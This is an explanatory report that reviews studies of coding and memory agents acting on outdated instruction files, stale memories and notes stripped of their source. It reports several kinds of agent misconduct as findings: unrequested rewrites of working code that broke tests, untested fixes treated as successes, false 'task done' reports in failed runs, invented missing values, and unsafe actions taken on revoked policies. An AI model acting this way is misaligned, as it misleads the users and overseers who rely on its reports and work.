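| What the agent had | Choices that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| The existing code and no standard | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse practice, and code that showed the better one | 0% |

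In the last condition, agents stored money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, although the surrounding code counted in whole cents. With no standard, they chose the better practice a third of the time, so the standard must have influenced their choice. In a related set of 39 trials covering two agent programs, agents also followed the standard on every contested choice, whether it was better or worse than the code.

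Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an outdated standard is worse than no standard. The 33% figure also shows that existing code is a weak guide even when no written rule contradicts it.

### Forty projects with outdated files

Xu and Wu ran a larger test with 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between conventions, such as whether to print status messages or send them to a log. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other.

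Xu and Wu put each convention in the instruction file for some projects and in the code for others, which kept models' habits from favoring either the file or the code. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models followed rules in coding tasks. Every model did worse on rules that went against its usual habits, by 5.8 percentage points on average.

One agent was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other was Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on each project twice with the ordinary setup and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs.

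Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on two of the 16 kinds of choice, money and configuration.

Noticing the conflict made little difference. Claude Code mentioned it in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed the conventions in four existing modules and wrote that they "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were the mistake. Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

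In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a defined set of column names with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer load the definition they needed.

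### A sentence that gives the code precedence

The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions whenever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. With it, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Codex CLI, which had almost never followed the code (0.8%), now did so in 88.3% of its choices, while Claude Code's share went up from 7.5% to 94.4%.

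With the sentence added, the rewrites stopped and the tests passed in all 160 runs, compared with 89.4% of runs without it. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. This fix is attractive mainly because nobody has to find the stale line first. A user adds the sentence once, and it applies to every project.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu explain the agents' behavior by how the file and the code reach the model:

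1. A developer records how the code works in the form of a command, such as "Use print() for progress messages".
2. The agent's software places the file in a user message, so the line arrives as an instruction.
3. The agent opens the code with a file-reading tool, so the code arrives as tool output.
4. AI developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, mainly as protection against planted text.
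5. When the file and the code disagree, the model follows the file, even if it has noticed the disagreement.

The extra sentence is also an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is obeying an instruction, even though the code itself ranks no higher than before. No other instruction covers what to do when the code and the instruction file disagree. This may be why the sentence worked in Claude Code despite its position. Claude Code loads a user's personal file before the project's file, and Anthropic's documentation gives project rules higher priority than personal ones.

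The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because Xu and Wu varied only the sentence. They didn't move the file's text into tool output or the code into a user message. An explicit order to prefer the code would probably have worked no matter why the agents had originally followed the file.

Other reasons are also plausible. A written rule is easier to apply than a pattern the agent has to infer from several modules. An agent might also assume that the file describes what the team wants and that the team hasn't yet updated the code to match, which would fit Claude Code's remark about the modules.

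The experiment with STYLE.md is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation. The tasks apparently included an instruction to reread the file, in which case it would have reached the model through a tool, just as the code did. The model still followed STYLE.md over the code every time. The explanation can still hold if telling a model to read a standard also gives the standard authority, as delegation does under OpenAI's rules. But then the outcome depends on the authority someone has given the text, and not just on the kind of message it arrives in. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, written form or reading order made the difference.

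Huang and colleagues came closer to testing position directly. In 916 runs with nine older models, they put contradictory rules in different places. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for the most influence, ahead of rules in descriptions of tools and skills (reusable procedures). The user's request came last in the prompt, but its rules had no more influence than those in system prompts and project files, so the models weren't simply following whatever they had read most recently.

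However, this test used only four pairs of rules and didn't include tool output. A more direct test would put the same outdated line in an instruction file in half the runs and on a page the agent opens in the other half.

### When the file is right and the code is wrong

In the 40 projects, the file was always the outdated source, but the agents weren't told this. If a team had adopted a new convention but not yet updated its old code, the precedence sentence would presumably push an agent just as strongly toward the code, which would then be the outdated source.

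Such cases may be common, because most of the broken rules that Ghimire and Damian found had been broken from the start. For rules of that kind, a disagreement often means that the code has yet to catch up with the rule. An agent with the precedence sentence might keep using a library that the team is trying to remove, or copy an old module that lacks a newly required security check. This pattern may not hold for rules about naming or formatting.

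The sentence also requires the agent to report each inconsistency, so a reviewer can catch the mistake. But models are worse at noticing a conflict when the fault is in the code. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) gave seven models 456 Java methods with their documentation, and inserted errors into one or the other. The models detected 67% to 94% of the documentation errors, but their detection rates were 21 to 43 percentage points lower when only the code was wrong. The code errors were in what the code did, and are probably harder to spot than a choice between printing and logging.

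As a more selective remedy, Xu and Wu also suggest training models to check descriptions of the code against the code while still obeying rules about how to work. But a line such as "Use print()" could be a description or a rule. Version history would often help. If the code switched to logging after someone wrote the line, the line is probably stale. If someone wrote the line after the switch, the team may want the code to change.

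### Three real stale lines

Mehtiyev and colleagues used three outdated lines from real projects. They chose cases where the relevant files had moved, so that a correct version of each line existed. One was the pyflow test command. Another, from cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, gave the location of a piece of code. The third, from a project called aghub, gave a procedure for adding a component and named a folder that had since moved.

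The researchers set 22 bug-fixing tasks, mostly with small bugs they had inserted themselves. Claude Code received only the bug report and whatever instruction files it loaded on its own. It attempted each task with the line left stale, corrected or removed, using two Claude models and five to seven repeats, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
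|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences depended largely on whether the task required what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the test command. None of the cog tasks required the file whose location was wrong, so the zero result doesn't show that the agents recognized the line as outdated.

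In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described the problem only vaguely, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accounted for 12 of those 16 runs. It searched the old folder even though the report also named the function's current module.

The agents rarely explained where they had found the old path. They used it in 133 runs but cited the instruction file beforehand in only two. A person reading the record of one of the other 131 would have had little reason to suspect the file.

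### The cost behind a successful task

The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale lines and 240 of 244 with the corrected ones, so a company that checked only whether its agents fixed bugs would have seen no problem.

Such a check can miss failures like that of the pyflow command. The folder named in the command no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell, which runs the commands, reported only that the second program had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one of these calls ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its own fix ran no tests.

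Nearly all the agents later found and ran the real tests, but Sonnet made about a third more tool calls per run with the stale command (7.8) than with the corrected one (5.8). This estimate is tentative because the difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. They couldn't detect a difference for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose runs varied much more.

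Two extra calls matter little in one task, but every later task that uses the line may repeat them. Over 100 similar tasks, the agents would make about 200 unnecessary calls that correcting one line would have prevented.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent reached the current location, typically within about two calls. Only 21 final replies mentioned the mismatch, none recommended correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited it. Leaving the file alone was defensible, since the task was to fix a bug, but failing to mention the problem was less defensible because the next agent would run into it again.

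Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder seemed to depend on when it encountered the problem. In one set of 20 runs, it usually ran the outdated command to check its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it ran the command earlier, to reproduce the bug, and never mentioned the folder.

Agents may rarely check documentation deliberately in everyday work too. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how coding agents find, read and write documentation, found no case of an agent checking documentation against code.

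Mehtiyev and colleagues propose safeguards, though they didn't test them. An agent's software could flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and the agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. If the agent works around a wrong path, it could propose the correction in its final reply.

### Correcting a line or deleting it

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting lines. The experiments suggest that deleting an outdated line is better than leaving it, and correcting it is better than deleting it.

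After the outdated instructions were deleted, agents almost stopped using the old pyflow folder, but they still tried the old aghub folder in 20 of 80 runs. No instruction file mentioned that folder any longer, so they had guessed it from the structure of the code. Deletion didn't save Sonnet any work on pyflow either. It still made 7.8 tool calls per run because, without the command, it had to work out how to test its fix. Similarly, in the STYLE.md experiment, agents chose the better practice 33% of the time when there was no standard and 100% of the time when there was a correct one.

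Agents don't reliably ask when information is missing. In a separate experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every value that a set of coding tasks depended on. The agents reported being blocked in only 17 of 46 trials. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its trials and GPT-5 in none of its eight. Some agents invented a value and carried on.

So deletion works best when nothing has replaced the old instruction. If the company closed the purge ticket without recording finance's twelve-month rule, the next agent with a full disk would have one fewer bad instruction to follow but still wouldn't know how long to keep the logs.

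### Why the results differ

The agents almost always followed the stale text in two of the studies, but in the study of real lines they followed it anywhere from never to almost always. The choice of model can't explain all of this difference, since Xu and Wu tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, and so did Mehtiyev and colleagues.

One reason is that the experiments with artificial conflicts used tasks that required the agent to make the disputed choices. In real projects, an agent may never need a particular line of the instruction file.

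Another possible explanation is that code following an outdated convention usually still works. If an agent prints a message instead of logging it, the program runs and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. When the instructions point to a missing folder, however, the agent has to look elsewhere.

The studies also counted different things. Xu and Wu examined the finished code, while Mehtiyev and colleagues counted any use of an old path, even if the agent abandoned it two calls later. The real stale lines had almost no effect on whether the agent fixed the bug. Averaging the results into a single rate at which agents follow stale instructions would therefore be misleading.

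### From code to wikis and tickets

None of these experiments tested a company's wikis or tickets. An agent opens a ticket with a tool, so if the explanation based on message position is right, it will probably give the purge order less weight than a line in an instruction file. But the coding agents could also see current code that contradicted the outdated instructions. Nothing on the payment server contradicts the purge order, because finance's decision is in a policy document that the agent may not have opened.

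Tool output can strongly influence what an agent does when no instruction competes with it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on error messages from tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) Five OpenAI models worked on tasks in which their login had expired. When the error message gave only the cause, the models completed 82% of the tasks, usually by logging in again with a tool they already had. When the message also included a suggestion to run a terminal command, they completed only 45%.

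The suggestion was honest advice for human developers, but these agents had no terminal, and many stopped working instead of using the login tool. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, the completion rate fell from 75% to 6%. An honest line in tool output can keep an agent from doing something it would otherwise have done correctly. But an error message responds to something the agent just did, so a three-year-old ticket might have less influence.

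The purge order also differs from the pyflow command because an agent obeying it would not run into a missing folder that made it look for newer information. The log directory exists, so the deletion would work and free up disk space. The employee would consider the task a success, and the company might not discover the loss until a customer disputed a payment months later.

Claude Code tends to follow the file and then report the conflict. This is tolerable in programming, where a colleague can review the change and version control can undo it. With the payment logs, the report would come too late, because the agent would already have deleted them. An agent has to raise the conflict before it takes an action that nobody can undo.

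A precedence rule could still help, but only if it names a source that deserves to come first. Giving current practice precedence over old tickets would be risky, since a directory full of old logs may only mean that a clean-up job has broken. A company could instead tell its agents that the retention schedule overrides any ticket about deleting records. That would settle whether to follow the purge order, as long as someone kept the schedule up to date. It wouldn't help with the restart ban unless the company also had a current policy on restarts.

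## Experiments with outdated memories and past experience

People write instruction files and can correct them, but an agent system writes much of its own memory, and often nobody reads it. Most experiments on outdated memories use facts, such as where someone lives or which room a meeting is in. The results may not apply to instructions, which are often harder to check.

### How memory software chooses what an agent sees

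Memory systems differ, but most work roughly like this:

1. **Write:** after a conversation, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and saves it as short notes.
2. **Update:** the software compares each new note with the stored ones. It may keep both, overwrite the old note, delete it or mark it as no longer valid.
3. **Retrieve:** when a task arrives, the software searches for the notes closest in meaning to the request and puts the best few in the prompt.

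Old and new versions of a fact usually match a request equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a memory store with two notes about the cyclist Peter Sagan, one naming his former team and one naming his current team. Both match the question of which team he rides for now. In a test with 468 real facts that had changed, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

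### Ranking by age

One remedy is to favor recent notes. *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated human behavior with characters in a game world, scored each memory as a weighted sum:

score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

Recency was 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. It halved about every 138 hours, or just under six days. The software rescaled all three parts to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

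This formula suits a simulation of what a person might recall, but it is a poor guide to whether a note is still valid. Each retrieval restarts the decay, so the score of a stale purge order that an agent reads every Friday never falls below 0.43, while the score of a sound safety rule that nobody has needed to read for a month falls to 0.03. In the earlier calculation of authority decay, only a confirmation by someone with authority restarted the decay.

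Murshed compared several ways to handle old versions. In a harder test, later notes used shortened names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

| Method | Current version ranked first, full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Similarity plus a recency weight | 78.4% | 41.9% |
| Find the closest matches, then put the newest first | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite any old note that is similar enough | 85.9% | 51.3% |
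| Overwrite any old note with exactly the same name | 97.2% | 16.9% |

Overwriting works only if the software can detect that two notes are about the same thing, and the purge ticket and finance's retention policy might not share any distinctive words.

Even a perfect ranking may not help, because the outdated note often stays in the prompt, lower in the list. Murshed compared two methods that ranked the same note first for every question, but only one removed old versions from the store. When the notes had no dates, the two models answering the questions were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points more accurate with the old versions removed.

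In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model four numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers were newer. When the three statements other than the answer were irrelevant, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When one of the three was an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. However, the "new" facts were invented and the old ones were often true, so the models may have favored answers that matched their training data.

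More elaborate forms of decay can still treat age as a measure of validity. In *FadeMem* (2026), a model checks whether two notes contradict each other. If they do, the software weakens the older one, and weakens it more the further apart their dates are, up to a limit. It therefore barely weakens a mistake that was corrected a minute later, although that mistake is just as wrong as one corrected a year later.

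### Changes that nobody announces

Often no later note directly contradicts the old one. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes a memory outdated without mentioning it. In one, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both conversations among unrelated ones, totaling up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked three kinds of question about each scenario.

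| Probe | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognizes that the old information no longer holds |
| Premise resistance | The user cycles every day, so plan the bike's maintenance. | Corrects the assumption |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Suggest a commute for this week. | Avoids cycling without a reminder |

Each score below is an average across two types of scenario. In one type, the old and new evidence concern the same thing, such as a home in Seattle and a new lease in Portland. In the other, a change in one thing affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

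| Model | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
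| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. The gap between the probes is more informative than the totals. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly that the user had stopped cycling, but it rarely objected to a request that assumed the user still cycled. Requests at work often contain such assumptions. For example, an employee who asks an agent to "run the Friday purge" assumes that the purge is still company policy.

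Indirect changes were harder to detect. Gemini scored 92% on state resolution when the evidence concerned the same thing, and 69% when the change had to be inferred from a change to something else. Finance's decision affects the purge ticket indirectly in this way.

Chao and colleagues also examined why LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems they tested, scored only 17.8%. For the first two probes, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. But even with that evidence in the prompt, it failed the premise resistance probe 99% of the time. It had rarely reconciled new notes with old ones when saving them. The old note was among the three closest matches to the new evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

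Their own prototype, CUPMem, does this work when new information arrives. A model finds older notes that the information might affect, including notes on other subjects, and keeps, retires or replaces each one or marks it as uncertain. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the score for policy adaptation was only 37.5%. CUPMem also uses many tokens. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on part of STALE, it used 1.92 to 2.13 million tokens per batch of test episodes, and one of those batches contained just 20 episodes.

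### Larger models and misleading dates

More capable models might ignore stale notes more reliably. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models ranging in size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In 150 scenarios, the prompt contained the correct value from an authoritative source and a stale note that contradicted it. For example, a calendar entry might list Room B while the note named Room A. The researchers then made the note look more convincing in stages, such as by dating it later than the calendar entry.

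| Model size | Followed a plain stale note | Followed the most convincing stale note |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were the most likely to follow the convincing one. When Hu and Ramachandran varied the date separately from the note's other features, a newer date increased reliance on the note by 26 and 15 percentage points in the two smaller models and by 52 and 56 points in the two larger ones. A date one day newer was enough to increase reliance. The larger models were better at reading the dates, which may be why the dates influenced them more. Of three Llama models, the two with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed large date effects.

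Following the more recent of two notes is usually sensible, so the mistake here was the wrong date, not simple gullibility. A memory system could make the same mistake by rewriting a three-year-old order during a clean-up and giving it today's date.

In another 150 scenarios, the stale note was the only relevant information, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This result is weaker evidence about their judgment, because they had to choose one of three options and had no other basis for choosing.

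Hu and Ramachandran tried several fixes in scenarios that contained both values. Marking each item with its source and date raised accuracy from 37% to 90% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% for the largest, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller models. Removing the stale note raised accuracy to at least 95% for all four. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. All four models are much smaller than those companies usually choose for demanding agent work, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

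### Agents that copy their own earlier work

An agent's memory also includes what it has done before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a simple calendar, a task list and a mail program. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for meeting participants was called "attendees" in the first version and "guests" in the second.

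An agent first completed a task on one version and then got a similar task on the other. Nobody told it about the change, but it could search the current documentation, and in some tests the tool description in its prompt included the new field name. If the agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and created a meeting with no participants.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
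|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% to 100% | 100% | 26% to 49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the incomplete condition, the documentation gave the range of a setting but omitted its meaning, such as "priority is 1 to 4" with no indication of which end was highest. Experience was very valuable in this condition while the service stayed the same, but worse than no experience after the service changed.

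Experienced agents had mostly stopped searching the documentation before they saved anything. They searched it first in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was out of date. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the current description but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

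More experience lowered the success rate from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Storing the experience in a memory file or a reusable script reduced the damage but didn't remove it, partly because 60% to 73% of the memory files contained the old field name or value.

Unlike the missing folder in the pyflow project, the old request produced no error that might have made the agents investigate.

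### Warnings, reminders and checks

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the second task. These are the results with complete documentation.

| Addition | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% |
| A system-prompt instruction to read the documentation before saving anything | 29% |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% |
| An instruction to check the saved result and correct any error | 91% |

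The notice didn't specify what had changed, but it gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation. Agents still had to decide to read it, and experienced agents seldom did.

The system-prompt instruction failed because agents followed it only once. They read the documentation in 98% of the earlier tasks but in 4% of the later ones. In other runs, agents gave reasons for not searching again, such as "I already know the format from the previous search." The instruction may have done harm because it led agents to read the old documentation, which then stayed in the conversation. Placing the same instruction next to the new request made every agent search again. But when the documentation was incomplete, it didn't contain the answer, and the success rate was only 25%.

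Of these measures, only checking the saved result helped substantially with both complete and incomplete documentation. With incomplete documentation, it raised success from 23% to 69%. The agents still made the old request first, then looked at what the service had stored and corrected it. This took an average of 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 for agents whose experience was current. An alternative that took fewer calls, 4.6 per task, was to have the service return the stored item after each change, which raised success from 45% to 79%.

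Checking after the action works for a calendar, because the agent can still add the missing guests, but it would be too late for the payment logs.

Agents can also pick up good habits from experience. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time. A company could therefore include a checking step in any procedure it saves for its agents to reuse.

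### Tracing what depends on an outdated memory

Correcting one memory can leave others that relied on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose software that records these links and follows them when something changes. In their hotel example, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out on January 10. The change then passes along a chain of two links:

1. The note that the news replaces, such as "the hotel has rooms", becomes *superseded*.
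2. A claim that the note supported, such as "this hotel suits the trip", becomes *needs verification*.
3. A decision that used the claim, such as a plan to stay there, becomes *historical only*.

Everything else stays *active*, including a similar note about another hotel. The software keeps all notes but ranks outdated ones lower for questions about the present and higher for questions about the past. It also checks whether a question assumes something that is no longer true.

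In the payment server case, finance's policy would supersede the purge order. A saved claim that the disk needs to hold only a week of logs would then have to be verified, and a decision to buy a small disk would become historical.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 such chains. It made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of the benefit came from checking the assumptions in questions. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions with a false assumption rose from 3 to 50. Without the step that follows links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old notes, and the model usually saw five items, including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself.

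The researchers also removed the hardest part of the task by supplying the links between notes, which a company's records rarely include. The test couldn't show whether PACMI discards too much, because every note further down a chain really was affected. In practice, a decision may have several reasons. If the company banned daytime restarts both because of a bank contract and because customers pay during the day, the end of the contract shouldn't cancel the ban. PACMI would still downgrade it, because it follows each broken link without checking whether another reason remains.

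Keeping old versions of notes helped PACMI answer questions about the past. It answered all of them correctly, while a simpler system that rewrote notes whenever something changed answered only 42% correctly. A company might need such answers to explain to an auditor why it deleted logs last year.

### Letting the newest version win

A simpler method is a deterministic freshness rule, in which ordinary code picks the newest note when several give different values for the same fact. Unlike a recency score, the rule compares a note only with other versions of the same fact, so an old note stays if there is no newer version. On one set of conflicting facts, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for keeping only the latest value, 58% for keeping every version, and 51% for a method based on recency.

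In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested how much of the gain comes from the rule itself. In their system, a model listed every statement that matched the question, each with its number, and code then picked the one with the highest number. Accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 67.2% when GPT-4o mini answered directly from the same search results. When the model, rather than code, picked from the list, accuracy was still 76.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from listing the competing versions before choosing one.

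The rule gave no clear benefit on 45 questions about longer, more natural conversations. The system answered 26 correctly, and the direct method answered 29. The rule also gave the wrong answer when someone asked for the previous value instead of the current one.

The newest entry may also be wrong. In *StateFuse* (2026), agents could verify disputed information before they acted. They confidently took the wrong action in 40% of cases when the memory kept only the latest entry, which hid the dispute, and in none when the memory preserved the conflict. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests software that can leave a conflict unresolved. The software reduced wrong overwrites by 45% on one set of tests and 68% on another, compared with always keeping the latest entry, but it settled fewer cases.

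An agent that prefers newer instructions would also have to check who has authority to give them. Otherwise, an intern's note from this morning would override finance's retention policy. The agent also needs dates or numbers that show the order of the versions. The test facts had these, but many company records don't.

### The cost of discarding valid memories

Any system that discards old notes will sometimes discard good ones. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested how such mistakes affect accuracy by starting with correct labels for which notes were current and then corrupting some of them. Removing the notes labeled outdated raised three models' accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points when all the labels were correct, but lowered it by 17.6 to 18.1 points when about half were wrong. The share of correct labels at which removal broke even ranged from 67% to 76%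 across the models, though Vinayaka warns against using these figures as general thresholds.

Losing a valid note did more harm than keeping a stale one. The table shows how accuracy changed in tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with keeping every note and ignoring the labels.

| Error rate | Errors that keep stale notes | Errors that discard current notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
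| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Labeling old notes instead of removing them still misleads the model when the labels are wrong. At the highest error rate, this approach lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 11.8 points. Vinayaka had more success by testing removal on half the questions, then removing notes for the other half only if removal had helped in the test. Across all the error rates, this gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always removing notes and 56.9% for never removing them.

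These scores weight every question equally. For a company, losing a note about a preferred meeting room matters far less than losing the restart ban, so a separate, stricter test for removing safety rules would make sense.

### Outdated directives in memory

Only two of these studies focus on memories of rules or bans that someone had withdrawn, and in both, a newer record contained the withdrawal. The changes in STALE were unannounced but concerned people's daily lives, and the calendar experiments were about how to use a tool. None of the experiments combines a company directive with an unannounced change elsewhere, as the purge ticket does.

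Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement in each of nine scenarios. In one scenario, the revoked policy was to delete audit logs after 24 hours. Two of the systems returned both versions, one only after the researchers changed a setting. Those two systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

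The memory software was partly at fault. It had recorded that the policy was revoked, but it ranked notes by similarity and passed on only their text, without status or date. In some scenarios, a model had two contradictory policies and no way to tell which was current. In five others, though, the system prompt explicitly forbade the unsafe action. Shen and colleagues built a filter that withholds revoked policies from the agent. It works if it can read the revocation mark or the two policies clearly conflict, so it wouldn't catch a purge order that nobody had marked as revoked.

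In Nakayashiki's experiment with a withdrawn discount ban, models that looked up the ban's source almost always acted on the withdrawal, but few looked it up. In a later version, they checked its source in 17% of trials when they could inspect two of six sources, and in 89% when they could inspect four. Adding the date of the latest source to every note didn't measurably help. Like the notice about the changed calendar, a date could show that something had changed but not whether the change mattered to the decision.

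The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often models violate a directive that is still in force when it is missing from their memory. When Nakayashiki removed a valid ban on using the discount but left the rest of the notes in place, including one about the discount's benefits, the models used it in 32 of 150 trials.

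## Experiments on source labels and the authority of a record

A date, a revocation mark, or information about who said something is useful only if it reaches the agent. Researchers have tested what happens when a saved note loses its source, and how far a label can compensate. Most of the tests use customer service requests or invented facts instead of company rules, but one group of cases closely resembles the purge ticket.

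### How a saved note loses its source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* illustrates authority collapse with two conversations. In one, a user says that they live in Seattle. In the other, the claim comes from a third-party report and the user never confirms it. An agent's memory software may save the same note from both: "The user lives in Seattle." Only the first conversation would justify changing the address in the user's profile, but an agent that reads the note later can't tell which conversation it came from.

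To measure it, the researchers built AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of conversations. They took 50 customer service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms and added seven kinds of claim to each. Both versions of a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one version the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a tool or from the assistant. Each source has a label:

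| Label | Source in the tests | What the agent may do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | The user stated or endorsed it | Act on it as the user's own fact, preference, decision or instruction |
| Attested | The assistant stated it | Cite it, but not treat it as what the user wants |
| Unendorsed | It arrived through a tool | Keep it as background, and ask the user before acting on it |

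The labels describe what a claim can justify, not how likely it is to be true. For example, a calendar can show that the user is free on Thursday at three without showing that they want a meeting then.

The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing products. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.5 with instructions adapted from Mem0. It saved none of the 350 claims that lacked the user's authority, so it couldn't misrepresent them. It also dropped 166 of the 350 claims that the user had stated. The absence of authority collapse therefore doesn't show that it kept track of sources.

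The models often dropped claims in the other combinations too. On average, they dropped 74.0% of the claims that lacked authority, saved 8.2% with their source and saved 17.8% without it. When they saved such a claim, they removed its source about two-thirds of the time.

The rate was higher for procedures, which are the closest match to the purge ticket. In these cases, a tool returned an outside procedure that could become a standing rule in the model's memory. The models saved 981 of these procedures and removed the source from 839, or 86%. The rate was 21% for outside suggestions that could become user preferences. An agent that reads "purge the log directory every Friday" in a ticket and saves a note about it may well leave its successor with a rule that seems to come from the company.

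Better instructions can reduce the problem. When the researchers told the models which claim to save, collapse rose from 21.6% of cases to 55.8%, because the models stopped dropping the claims. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement, collapse fell to 9.9%. The rate with these fuller instructions varied widely by model, at 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

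### Acting on a note without a source

A missing source does harm only if the agent would have acted differently had it known the source. To test this, the researchers gave seven models a saved note and a task that needed a detail from the note, such as the user's home city. They counted how often each model used the detail when the user had authorized it and when nobody had.

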